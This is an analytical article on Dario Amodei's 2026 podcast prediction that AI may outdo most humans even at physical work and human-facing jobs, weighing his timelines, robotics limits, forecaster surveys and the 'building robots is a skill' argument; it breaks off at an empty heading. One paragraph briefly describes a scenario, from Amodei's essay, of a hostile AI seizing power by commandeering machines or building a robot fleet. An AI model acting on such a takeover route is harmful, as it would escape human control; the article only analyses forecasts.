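# Amodei's prediction that AI may outperform humans at almost everything, including physical work

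## What Amodei said about AI, robots and the human touch

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American artificial intelligence company Anthropic, said in a podcast interview that it was "possible, maybe even likely" that AI would in the long run be better than most people at basically everything, including the physical world, robotics and "the human touch". He argued, in two sentences, that building robots is a skill, so AI may help with that too. His prediction is broader than most of his writing about AI, which deals with work that a person can do at a computer. He made the claim at the end of an exchange that he had begun by saying that physical and human-centred work would keep its value.

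In the interview (transcript published by The Singju Post, 2026), Amodei said he had earned a physics degree and a doctorate in biophysics and had held a research post at Stanford's medical school. He said he turned to AI when biology began to look too complicated for humans to understand. He then worked at Baidu and Google, led research at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. Anthropic makes the AI model Claude and sells it mainly to other businesses.

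The interviewer, Nikhil Kamath, is an Indian investor who co-founded the stockbroking firm Zerodha. His podcast, *People by WTF*, is aimed at aspiring entrepreneurs. He and Amodei met in Bangalore, Kamath's home city and a centre of India's IT outsourcing industry. They probably recorded the conversation around 16 February, because *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* (Munis, 2026), an article about software jobs, includes a photograph of Amodei at an Anthropic event in the city on that date. *The AI Tsunami is Here & Society Isn't Ready* (Flecto, 2026), a summary page named after the video, lists it as 68 minutes long and released on 24 February.

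### Language models and robots

Claude is a language model, an AI model that developers train mainly on text and now often on images too. It is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the right fragment slightly more probable. Developers then train the model by trial and error. Amodei told Kamath that in this stage the model gets problems in mathematics or programming and tries different ways of solving them. He listed the ingredients as data, computing power and model size, and compared the process to a chemical reaction that stops if any one ingredient runs short.

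A language model produces text, which can be an essay, an answer to a question about a video clip, a working program, or a command that other software carries out. A model that can issue commands can operate nearly anything a person operates with a keyboard and a screen. People in the field call it an agent when it does so over many steps with little supervision.

A robot also needs sensors, motors, a body and a policy. The sensors include cameras, gauges that measure the angle of each joint, and sometimes pads that register touch. The motors move the joints, and the body is the frame with its arms, legs or wheels and any gripper or hand. The policy is the program or model that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. To pick up a cup, the policy takes in the camera image and the joint angles and sends the motors a command to move the arm slightly towards the cup. The sensors then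 register the arm's new position, and the policy works out the next small movement. This loop typically repeats many times a second until the gripper has closed and the cup is off the table.

Knowing a lot about cups does not by itself provide that loop. In *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, Sexton wrote in May 2025 that language models had only factual intelligence, which some people call "internet AI", and that robots would need "embodied AI", with spatial reasoning and physical dexterity. This understated what language models could do even then, since writing working software takes more than recalling facts, but Amodei drew roughly the same distinction in Bangalore.

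A robot's body can also limit what it does. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a published conversation, one participant grants that some robots walk, pick things up and have the equivalent of eyes and ears, but thinks the humanoid robots on the market are nowhere near people at handling objects. A human hand has many touch sensors, moves very precisely and has many degrees of freedom, meaning independent ways its joints can move. According to another remark in the conversation, roboticists disagree about whether bodies are really what holds robots back. So AI getting better at "building robots" could mean better bodies, better policies or both, and Amodei did not specify which.

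### The exchange with Kamath

The discussion of robots grew out of a question about jobs in India. Kamath, who had watched the IT services industry transform Bangalore, asked what part India would play in AI. Amodei answered that Anthropic wanted to work with the big Indian IT companies, which sell programming and consulting to clients around the world, and had begun to do so with most of them. These companies knew the Indian market better than Anthropic did.

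Kamath replied with the example of the steam engine. At the start of such a change, he said, the machine needs a human to operate it, but the human matters less and less once assembly lines arrive. He wondered whether the IT companies would look like "the man behind the steam engine" in ten years. He also asked "what happens to the operator?" if the tool becomes so simple that it doesn't need one.

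Amodei conceded that AI agents would automate more over time and that this was a problem for everyone, including Anthropic. But he expected other "moats" (advantages that competitors cannot easily copy) to become more important. His first example was the physical world, where he said AI models "have not done a lot". He thought robotics would probably happen at some point, but called it "a distinct thing from what's happening now with AI". His other example was consultants' network of relationships with clients and their knowledge of how institutions work. He connected both examples to Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process which nobody has sped up come to limit the whole. He concluded that the technology was very broad but "does have its limits".

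"I don't know if I buy that fully," Kamath said. He thought that if people let AI handle some of their conversations, agents could plausibly maintain most business relationships one day, and then having a network of contacts wouldn't protect anyone.

This objection challenged the human half of Amodei's answer. He replied that every chain of companies ends with consumers, who are people, and mentioned that radiologists are still in demand although AI has become good at reading scans. He then conceded that the same might not hold everywhere. AI might advance into areas it had not yet reached, he said, and "maybe that'll happen fast". He preferred to watch what AI does and adapt one step at a time. He made the remark about the long run directly after that.

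Amodei's two statements fit together better in context than as separate quotations. He described physical and human-centred work as a refuge for the present and the near future, then admitted when pressed that it might not last. A few minutes later, when Kamath asked what young Indians should study, he again recommended working with people and in the physical world.

### The wording of the remark

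Amodei, not Kamath, asked whether AI would be better than us at "basically everything", and whether it would outdo "most humans" even at physical work, robotics and "the human touch". He answered "yeah" and said he thought it was "possible, maybe even likely". He noted that this went beyond the AI he had described in his essays, which is "purely virtual". His reason was that people can learn to build robots, as with any other skill, so AI might improve our ability to do that too.

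Amodei hedged his answer in several ways. It gives no date beyond "in the long run". "Most humans" allows for some people to stay ahead, so a surgical robot could fit the description and still be worse than the best surgeons. The first version of the question used "us" instead, so it is not quite certain which comparison his "yeah" accepts, but the narrower one came last and seems the fairer reading. "Possible" commits him to very little. "Likely" would normally mean a better than even chance, but he qualified it with "maybe even". He seems to take the prospect seriously and might, if pushed, put its probability above one half.

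The most important hedge in the argument is in Amodei's reason: "Maybe the AIs will make us better at that." Taken literally, this means human engineers will keep designing robots, using AI as a programmer uses a coding assistant. But "us" could also loosely mean civilisation as a whole, in which case AI might do the designing. If engineers stay in charge, their time and attention limit how fast robots improve, however capable the AI becomes. If AI does the designing, that limit goes away, but physical machines still have to be built and tested.

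"The human touch" almost certainly means dealing with people, not a robot's sense of touch, since the phrase came after talk of client relationships and of radiologists who explain scans to patients. Skill at building robots bears on whether AI can do physical work, but it has little bearing on whether a patient would want to hear bad news from a machine. Amodei offered no separate reason for thinking that AI would outperform humans at dealing with people.

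The Singju Post's transcript lightly tidies Amodei's words. NDTV's *What's Anthropic's Plan In India?*, for instance, quotes him as saying "gonna" where the transcript has "going to". The central phrase, "possible, maybe even likely", looks reliable because The Free Press Journal and Firstpost's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI may outperform humans* (2026) both quote it in the same form.

The wording "almost everything" is less well supported. Firstpost prints "at almost everything" as a quotation from Amodei, and The Free Press Journal uses "almost everything" in a subheading, but the transcript has "basically everything". Amodei did say "almost everything" a year earlier. Windows Central quotes him telling the Wall Street Journal at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost everything", and eventually better than "all humans at everything, even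 robotics". The Decoder also quotes him on models that get "better than us at almost everything". "Basically everything" and "almost everything" mean nearly the same thing, but the Davos statement extends to all humans while the podcast remark covers only most, so combining them overstates the later remark.

### Press coverage

Most of the coverage focused on other parts of the interview. Amodei had said earlier that AI was close to human-level intelligence and that society had not noticed, "as if this tsunami is coming at us" while people explained it away as a trick of the light. The video and many of the reports took their titles from that image. The Free Press Journal's *‘AI Tsunami’ Is Coming; World Dangerously Underprepared* (2026), a story from the news agency IANS, led with it and omitted the robotics remark. NDTV's video item, *'An AI Tsunami Is Coming, And No One’s Ready'*, did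 much the same. Angelo's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, combined the tsunami remark with Amodei's unease about how much power a few AI companies have gathered. The other popular topic was the future of coding jobs, which a separate NDTV report covered.

The outlets that reported the remark tended to make it sound stronger. The Free Press Journal, in its longer account of the exchange, treated it as the most striking moment of the conversation and reported that Amodei "was asked" the question, although he had volunteered the concession. Firstpost opened by saying that AI may "soon" be smarter than people, and Flecto's summary has Amodei answering that AI will probably surpass humans, and sooner than most expect. Amodei's answer did not say how soon this might happen. The closest he came was "maybe that'll happen fast", which he said a moment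 earlier about AI spreading into new areas in general. NDTV also credited the steam engine comparison to Amodei, but Kamath made it while arguing against him.

### Powerful AI, and why the remark goes beyond it

The "purely virtual" AI that Amodei had in mind is what he calls powerful AI. He defined the term in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated the definition in full in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a month before the podcast came out. Powerful AI is a model, probably similar in form to today's language models, that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use everything available to a remote worker: text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, as a capable employee would, asking for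 clarification where necessary.

Under Amodei's definition, the computers that trained the model could also run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on separate tasks or work together on one. He summarizes the definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He adds that the physical world, or the software the model interacts with, may slow it down.

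Under Amodei's definition, powerful AI has no body of its own, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and "in theory, it could even design robots or equipment for itself to use". The definition therefore already included the idea behind the podcast remark, as a possibility. Amodei returns to the idea later in the same essay, when he considers whether a hostile country of geniuses could seize power. He writes that the best counterargument is that it would have no bodies. He replies that it could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and could also "accelerate robotics R&D or build a fleet of robots". Here he describes AI building the robots itself and doesn't mention it making "us" better at building them.

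But being able to control a robot doesn't make an AI good at physical work. A person can learn to control an excavator in a short lesson and still dig a bad trench. The definition requires the model to be more skilled than the most capable humans only in what it does through a computer's interfaces. It sets no standard for how well a robot under the model's control should fold a shirt or lift a patient, and it doesn't cover whether people would accept AI in place of human company. A country of geniuses could exist exactly as Amodei describes it while plumbers and nurses remained better than any machine at most of their work. The podcast remark is a forecast about that remaining work, but its standard is better than most humans, which is lower than the essays' standard of better than the best.

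## Better than whom, at what and by when

The prediction, as Amodei put it to Kamath in Bangalore, is too loose to check. He did not specify which humans he meant, how many tasks count as "basically everything", what makes a machine better at a task, or when this would happen. His other statements partly address the timing, and surveys of AI researchers show how much a forecast can change when the definition changes.

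### Which people and which tasks

Outperforming "most humans" takes little ability in skilled work such as surgery, which most humans can't do at all. A machine that closed simple cuts neatly and botched everything else would still be better at surgery than most people, but no hospital would want it. Outperforming most humans is hard at everyday tasks such as carrying a full cup up the stairs or getting a key into a lock, because nearly every adult has had decades of practice.

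A more useful comparison is with the people who do the task for a living. Amodei probably had something like this in mind, since the conversation was about jobs. On that reading, "better than most" means outperforming a little more than half the trade, which is close to "better than the average worker." "Better than every human" is a much higher standard in some jobs than in others. The best warehouse packer may be only somewhat faster than the average one, while the best surgeons take on operations that most of their colleagues would refuse. The difference between the two standards also matters for wages, because the top half of a trade can still sell better work than a machine that is only just above average, but nobody can once the machine beats everyone.

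The number of tasks the prediction covers matters at least as much. *What work can robots do?* (2026), a study from Amodei's company, Anthropic, estimates that robots can already perform three quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, which make up 34% of working hours. It defines robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act, and adds that they can do most of these tasks only in limited settings. If doing most physical tasks in some setting were enough, the physical part of Amodei's prediction would already be close to true. A claim about "all tasks", by contrast, would be false until machines mastered the very last one, even if that were something as specialized as restoring church organs. "Basically everything" falls between the two and seems to allow a few exceptions of that kind, but not a whole trade such as plumbing.

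### Four standards for "better"

People who argue about what robots can do often have different standards in mind. Four of them matter here:

- **Able:** a robot has done the task at least once, in some setting.
- **Reliable:** it does the task nearly every time, in the places where people need it done.
- **Cheaper:** it does the task at the same quality for less money, after counting the machine, the repairs and the people who supervise it.
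- **Preferred:** the people it serves would choose it over a person.

A robot that can do every step of a job may still be unreliable at the whole job, because small chances of failure add up over many steps. Suppose a repair takes 50 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time. If the failures are independent and it can't recover from them, it completes the whole repair only about 60% of the time (0.99^50). To finish 95 repairs in 100, it must fail at no more than about one step in a thousand. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again will do better than this, unless a mistake does damage that trying again can't fix, such as cracking a pipe.

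Language models have had the same problem with computer work. In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that he had asked models to pick the best clips from a transcript. They did perhaps a "seven-out-of-ten job", so Patel still hired people, partly because a person improves with feedback over months. Amodei said that models' reliability at using a computer was one of the things holding back deployment. He recalled that scores on a standard test of that skill had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in a year and a quarter.

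Cost rules out robots for far more job tasks than lack of ability does. Anthropic finds robots cost-competitive for just 0.3% of job tasks, and lists preferences and regulation as further barriers. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, gave an example of preference in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*. The host asked which part of the economy artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the full range of tasks) would affect last. Clark guessed the artisanal end of the trades, and gardening in particular, because some customers want a particular tradesman for his reputation or taste as well as his skill.

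A machine can meet these standards in any order. A robot vacuum cleaner does a worse job than a careful person but sells because it is cheap. Some patients might be embarrassed to have a nurse wash them and prefer a machine, even if it were slower.

For physical work, Amodei's "better" most naturally means working reliably and getting better results than most workers do. He didn't mention cost, so the prediction could come true while robots remained too expensive for most employers. Where work depends on the human touch, quality is hard to separate from preference, since a good bedside manner is largely one that patients like.

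### A plumber, a nurse and a surgeon

A plumber called to a leak in an old house doesn't know what the job is until a floorboard comes up. The pipes may be lead in one room and copper in the next, and the shutoff valve may have seized. A robot would have to reach the pipe, judge how much force a corroded fitting can bear, and stop before it breaks. One good repair in a laboratory mock-up would meet the first standard, but a householder cares how often repairs fail. Robots seem unable to manage even the mock-up repair. Anthropic reports that they can do little of the work in general repair jobs, even in highly controlled environments. Clark's point about preference probably matters less here than in gardening, because someone with water coming through the ceiling will usually take whoever can get there first.

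Whether a machine outperforms a nurse depends on how one describes the task. Machines have long been better at raising heavy weights, since an ordinary patient hoist can lift more than any nurse. But lifting is the easy part of moving a sick person from a bed to a chair. The nurse also has to work a sling under someone who is in pain, notice if they turn pale, and persuade them to lean forward at the right moment. On a ward with 50 such moves a day, a machine that dropped one patient in a thousand would drop somebody about every three weeks. Patients' preferences also affect how well the machine performs, because a person who is frightened of it and stiffens is harder to move safely. Anthropic places nursing, along with general repair, among the jobs where present robots can do little.

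Most surgical robots in hospitals today follow the movements of a surgeon's hands, so a good result shows that the surgeon is good with the tool. Only operations that a machine carried out unaided would count towards Amodei's claim. Even then, a machine could be better than most surgeons for years before anyone could show it, because serious errors are rare. By a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* operations with no serious error, one can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100 would therefore take about 300 operations with no serious error, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000.

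A fair version of the physical half of the prediction might be that robots under AI control, working unaided in ordinary homes, hospitals and building sites, will do at least nine in ten physical job tasks better than the median person who does them for a living. The nine-in-ten threshold is arbitrary, and a stricter reader could ask for 99 in 100. The claim also needs a deadline, because a prediction about what happens "in the long run" can never be shown to be wrong, though it could be shown to be right.

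### Amodei's dates

Amodei has given many dates for AI that works through a computer, and they have barely changed over a year and a half. In the Davos interview of January 2025, he said he didn't know whether AI would overtake almost all humans by 2027, and that it could plausibly take longer, but not "a whole bunch longer". Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'*, which reproduces an Ars Technica report, gives this as "within two to three years". In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said with 70 or 80 percent confidence that models able to do anything a person can do on a computer were two, three or maybe four years away.

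In a discussion at Davos in January 2026, released as a World Economic Forum podcast, the moderator reminded Amodei of an earlier forecast of 2026 or 2027. He replied that he didn't think it would turn out to be "that far off". A few weeks later, he told Patel the odds were roughly even for one to three years and 90% for within ten years. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for only "a year or two longer". The scaling laws are the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers add computing power.

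In calendar years, the dates in these statements are 2027 to 2028, 2027 to early 2029, early 2027 to early 2029, and mid-2027 to mid-2028. Amodei's dates didn't slip by more than a year over this period, as they would have if he had always said "two more years". He also treats the date as one that companies could choose to delay. In September he argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026).

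All these dates are for powerful AI, which has no body, though some of the wording makes this easy to miss. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years if the current trend continues, a sentence that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted. The trend he means is improvement at cognitive skills, so "everything" very likely means everything people do by thinking. Fortune (2026) called the essay's timing perhaps Amodei's most explicit prediction yet, and reported that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years". But Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away and could also be "considerably further out".

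His statements about robots are much vaguer. At Davos in 2025 he mentioned robotics in a separate sentence that begins "And then eventually", so his forecast of two to three years doesn't apply to it. In March 2025 he said that even a country of geniuses "can't do everything" because of restrictions in the physical world. Later at the same event he predicted, again without a date, that AI would eventually do everything humans can, in every industry. In the January 2026 essay, Amodei considered the idea that jobs would move to the physical world, and thought this might buy some time, "but I'm worried it won't buy much". He argued that machines already did much of the physical labour in manufacturing and would soon do the driving, and that powerful AI would speed up the development of robots and then control them.

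Only the Patel interview gives a number for the timing. Patel pointed out that a person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control, while AI models couldn't do so productively. He suggested that AI that learned as people do would solve robotics at once. Amodei answered that human-like learning was just one route. Models might also practise on video games or simulated robots and generalise from there, or learn while using the machine. Once they had the skill, he said, "robotics will be revolutionized", in both the design and the control of robots. He estimated that this would "maybe tack on another year or two".

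Adding one or two years to one to three gives early 2028 to early 2031. That is the closest Amodei has come to giving a deadline, but it rests on what he called a hunch. He made the remark just after asking himself whether robotics would earn trillions of dollars, so the extra year or two may be for adoption as much as for ability. "Revolutionized" could also describe something well short of outperforming the median plumber.

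In all of these statements, Amodei expected AI to succeed at robotics, but between January 2025 and February 2026 his timeline shortened from "eventually" to a year or two after powerful AI. His answer to Kamath, given in the same month as the Patel interview, sounds more cautious. He gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving within ten years and expected robots to follow within two more, so he should have called the outcome likely by the late 2030s without adding "maybe even". One explanation is that the Kamath remark also covered the human touch, about which he is "a little more uncertain" in the January essay. He may also have meant less by "revolutionized" than by "better than most humans".

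His record on programming gives some idea of how to read such forecasts. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. In February 2026 he told Patel that this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. He then called it "a very weak criterion" and listed progressively harder ones: AI writing 100% of the code, doing 90% of everything a software engineer does, doing all of it, and finally reducing demand for engineers by 90%. People had heard the 90% forecast and assumed he meant the last of these. Fortune similarly judged that he had been largely accurate about when capabilities would arrive and less so about their effects. A forecast that robots will soon do most of a job's tasks likewise doesn't imply that they will soon do all of them, or that demand for workers will fall sharply.

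One or two extra years may be too few. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *The Industrial Explosion* that physical automation will start later than the automation of thinking and move more slowly. It estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. Better AI can also help develop the next AI as soon as its training ends, while using robots to make robots involves a longer delay.

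The historical trend is slower still. According to Anthropic, over the past 50 years robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work that they previously couldn't. At that rate, it would take about 34 years to halve the quarter of physical tasks that robots still can't do, and a task counts as one they can do even if they can do it only in some setting. The trend doesn't refute Amodei, who argues that AI will break it, but his timing requires AI to break it by a wide margin.

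### How other forecasters define the goal

Many forecasts of human-level AI leave out robots. Benjamin Larsen, who leads a World Economic Forum council on AGI, gave its working definition in the podcast about Davos as a system that can perform tasks demanding human-like cognition "in a range of digital settings". Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, appeared beside Amodei and kept to an earlier forecast of a 50% chance of a system with all the *cognitive* capabilities of humans by the end of the decade. He thought one or two ingredients might still be missing, such as the ability to come up with a new hypothesis. He also expected slower progress in some natural science than in coding or mathematics, because people have to test the results by experiment.

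*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the best-known survey of researchers, sets a much harder test than Amodei's remark. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Amodei's remark requires neither every task nor lower cost. The survey's test is more lenient in one way, because it excludes aspects of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being acceptable as a jury member. This removes some of what Amodei called the human touch. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

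The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047. But the survey also asked some respondents about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for that was 2116.

On the face of it, the second date should be no later than the first, because an occupation is made of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues weren't sure what caused the gap, but they pointed to differences in how they had asked the questions. They asked about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, before asking about all occupations. Thinking about a surgeon's working day probably brings to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. Only the questions on tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue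 without major disruption. Some respondents may also think of an occupation as more than the sum of its tasks, or may have considered what society would accept despite being told to consider only what is feasible.

Whatever the cause, a change of wording moved the answer by most of a century, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either date. The dates are also old, since the researchers answered in autumn 2023. Respondents to the 2022 survey had given 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the forecasts moved 13 and 48 years earlier in a single year. Since then, as Amodei notes in the January essay, models have gone from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. The survey is best read as a record of what researchers expected before that happened.

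In a long-running question, the forecasting site Metaculus asks forecasters when someone will announce the first general AI system. To avoid a vague definition, it requires a single system that can pass four specific tests. The first three are a two-hour conversation in which expert judges can't tell the system from a person, a broad set of exam questions, and a set of programming problems. In the fourth, the only physical test, the system must control a robot that assembles a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from ordinary written instructions. During 2025, the middle forecast was in the early 2030s, near the late end of the range that Amodei's remarks to Patel imply.

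Assembling the Ferrari kit is a good test of dexterity, because the parts are small, some of them bend, and an early mistake can spoil the whole model. But one successful demonstration is enough to pass, so a pass shows that a robot can do the task, but not how many kits it ruined beforehand or how much it cost. The kit also has parts in known shapes and a manual that shows where each one goes, which a plumber working under the floor of an old house doesn't have.

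## The argument that building robots is a skill

Getting from the idea that building robots is a skill to machines that outperform most people at physical work takes several steps that Amodei left unstated. With those steps filled in, the argument might run like this:

1. What holds robots back is mainly how well people design, build and control them, not a law of nature.
2. AI will surpass people at technical skills, including engineering.
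3. Enough engineering skill will produce robots that match or beat people at most physical work.
4. So AI will probably surpass people at physical work too.

Amodei might word some of this differently, but he told Patel that models would be "much better than humans" at designing robots. The argument is attractive partly because the AI needs no physical skill to start with. Engineers have built cranes to lift cars they couldn't lift themselves, and an AI that has never held a wet plate might still design a gripper that can hold one.

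Doubts about the separate premises add up. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each of the three an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all three hold is then about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), barely enough to justify "maybe even likely". The conclusion is at least that likely, because human engineers might build very capable robots even if AI never surpassed them at engineering.

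### Does anything in nature rule it out?

The human body is made of ordinary matter, and it can climb ladders and thread needles on a few meals a day. This is the simplest evidence that physics permits a machine that can do the same.

Remote-controlled machines are more direct evidence. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Binder takes this to mean that robots have mostly lacked a competent controller. A longer essay in the same series, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, extends the point to human hands. Amputees farm, weld and work in construction with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid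 fingers on a cable with almost no sense of touch. People with anaesthetised fingertips fumble, but they can still pick up a brimming glass without spilling it.

These cases show that a clever controller can do a lot with a crude hand, but not that it can work as fast or as well as someone with a good hand. A farmer with a split hook also still has a human shoulder, back and sense of balance.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee raised the deeper doubt that robots might never match the human hand at certain tasks. In the conversation that Asterisk published, he said that aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. The hand may be similar, since a cut finger heals, unlike a steel one. The body proves that such a machine can exist, but bodies grow, and nobody knows how to make one in a factory. Ajeya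 Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied that AI might skip steel and plastic and develop technology inspired by biology. Lee granted that enough smart AI would probably "figure something out", but thought it might take decades.

How much a sceptic has to prove depends on the deadline. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines this with an economic model that includes "bottleneck" tasks. A task is a bottleneck if the economy can't grow without limit unless people or machines do ever more of it, or unless each extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable. When computing power is finite, people can keep physical bottleneck work because automating it costs too much. When computing power grows without limit, the same result requires a much stronger assumption, that at least one essential physical task is infinitely costly to automate. Expense is therefore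 a reason to doubt that robots will match people by 2035. But Amodei predicted only that this would happen "in the long run", and to dispute that, a sceptic has to name a task that no amount of computing could automate, which is hard to do.

### Will AI master engineering?

Engineers do much of the work of designing a robot on a computer, where they draw parts, calculate stresses, write control software and order components. Amodei defines powerful AI as able to do all of that, so if it arrives, this premise is nearly true. The objection concerns engineering knowledge that is never recorded on a computer.

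Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop one particular machine from failing. This knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it every day without having written it down, and some couldn't write it down if asked.

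Cotra answered that automating that work would be profitable, so companies would train AI on what the technicians know. Cotra also argued that a sufficiently general AI could study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Binder adds that office jobs also require a lot of tacit knowledge, so an AI that had mastered every remote job would already have shown that it can acquire such knowledge. Developers could then copy what it had learned as many times as they liked, whereas human apprentices must each be trained.

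These are good answers to the claim that AI could never learn such things. They are weaker on how long learning would take, because the AI needs access to the machine and permission to make mistakes on it. A chip factory would limit the AI's practice if every session ruined a batch of wafers.

Some engineering knowledge doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows how long a new type of gearbox will last in a dusty warehouse until some have run there. Engineers can speed up the wear with heavier loads and higher temperatures, but they have to judge how well the results apply to normal use.

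Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, questions whether skill in one technical field brings skill in others. Reed accepts that AI systems are starting to build their successors, but denies that automating AI research is enough to produce superintelligence across all fields. For robots, the worry would be that an AI becomes very good at improving AI, where a computer can often score an attempt quickly, but learns little about why hydraulic seals leak. Amodei expects skill to transfer more than Reed does. He told Patel that coding was moving fast while some other parts of AI research were not, but that once models were building their successors "and building everything else", the whole economy would move at about the same pace. The premise seems strong for designing and programming robots, but less certain for the factory processes that turn a design into a part.

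### Is skill enough?

Amodei himself gave one of the better lists of reasons for doubt in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he warned that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". More intelligence adds little to a project that is short of something else, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes. He named five things that might be in short supply. His examples came mostly from science and medicine, but each limit has a counterpart in robotics.

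- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow at their own pace, and Amodei says the same of hardware. Running a knee joint for 10,000 hours at normal speed takes almost 14 months, however clever the engineer is.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Robot developers have no equivalent of the internet's text.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people can today. A tangled cable is hard to predict for related reasons.
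- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and the duty not to hurt anyone slow down medical trials. They would also stop a hospital from letting a robot practise lifting on frail patients.
- **Physical laws.** Amodei's examples include the speed of light and the minimum energy that computation requires. A robot's motors give off heat, and its battery can hold only so much energy for its weight.

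Some of these limits apply to people too, so they give people no advantage over robots. The human body obeys the same physical laws, and an electrician, who can't predict how a cable will fall either, copes by feeling it and adjusting. The speed of testing, the lack of data and the rules that protect people matter more, because they delay the development of robots while human workers already have their skills.

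Binder's argument that skill would be enough depends on changing the work as well as the robot. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* looks at the jobs an economy would need to keep building more factories and robots, and groups their tasks by what automating them would require. Over half of the tasks are unnecessary in such an economy or could be done by a remote worker. Operating machines such as cranes accounts for 6%, and looking at or measuring things for 8%. The remaining 33% require movement and dexterity.

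About half of this manual work happens in factories, where designers can remove much of the variation that makes tasks hard for robots. Another 32% is outdoor work, and 18% is in maintenance and repair jobs. Engineers can often avoid tasks that are too fiddly, for example by building and testing a power room in a factory before delivering it, or by replacing a failed module and repairing it on a bench. Binder guesses that if everything had to be automated today, AGI would still fail at a few percent of tasks, mainly work done blind and by feel, and routing floppy things such as cables. The rest would be "engineering rather than new science".

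This is a strong argument about new factories, but Amodei's prediction covers much more. Binder leaves out waiters, doctors, babysitters and carers, because an economy doesn't need them to make robots. Redesigning the workplace also doesn't help much with plumbing in an old house, which is largely reaching into awkward places and working by feel. Binder expects some of that work to stay manual for a while. Even for construction, Binder judges the work as a whole and admits to not having graded the tasks one by one.

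### Does the essay contradict the podcast?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei at first seems more sceptical about robots than in his podcast remark. He wrote that people would probably keep a relative or even absolute advantage in the physical world "for a significant time". But he then predicted that in the long run AI would become so effective and so cheap that the ordinary economic reasons for employing people would no longer apply. He also expected intelligence to find ways around most of the five limits over time, for example by building better instruments to collect missing data, and treated only physical laws as absolute.

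He told Kamath much the same thing, that physical work is a refuge for now but perhaps not for ever. The essay is harder to reconcile with his interview with Patel, because few people would call the extra "year or two" he allowed for robotics a significant time.

The essay also suggests a way to judge whether a field would benefit from more intelligence. Amodei thought that biology would, partly because its great discoveries often came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries came from small, underfunded projects, and most discoveries didn't depend on one another, so researchers with enough talent could pursue hundreds at once.

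Robotics gives a mixed result on this test. If Binder is right that capable robot arms existed for decades before a good controller did, that delay resembles the one with CRISPR. Reliability seems different, because engineers tend to achieve it through many small repairs, and they find each one by running the previous version. Lee described Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that travel at four miles an hour. Six years earlier he had watched them work well at a university and written that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots aren't everywhere, and Lee couldn't name any major hardware breakthrough that it had been waiting for. He suspected that a combination of reliability, repairs, human labour and thin profits had slowed their spread.

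### Amdahl's law

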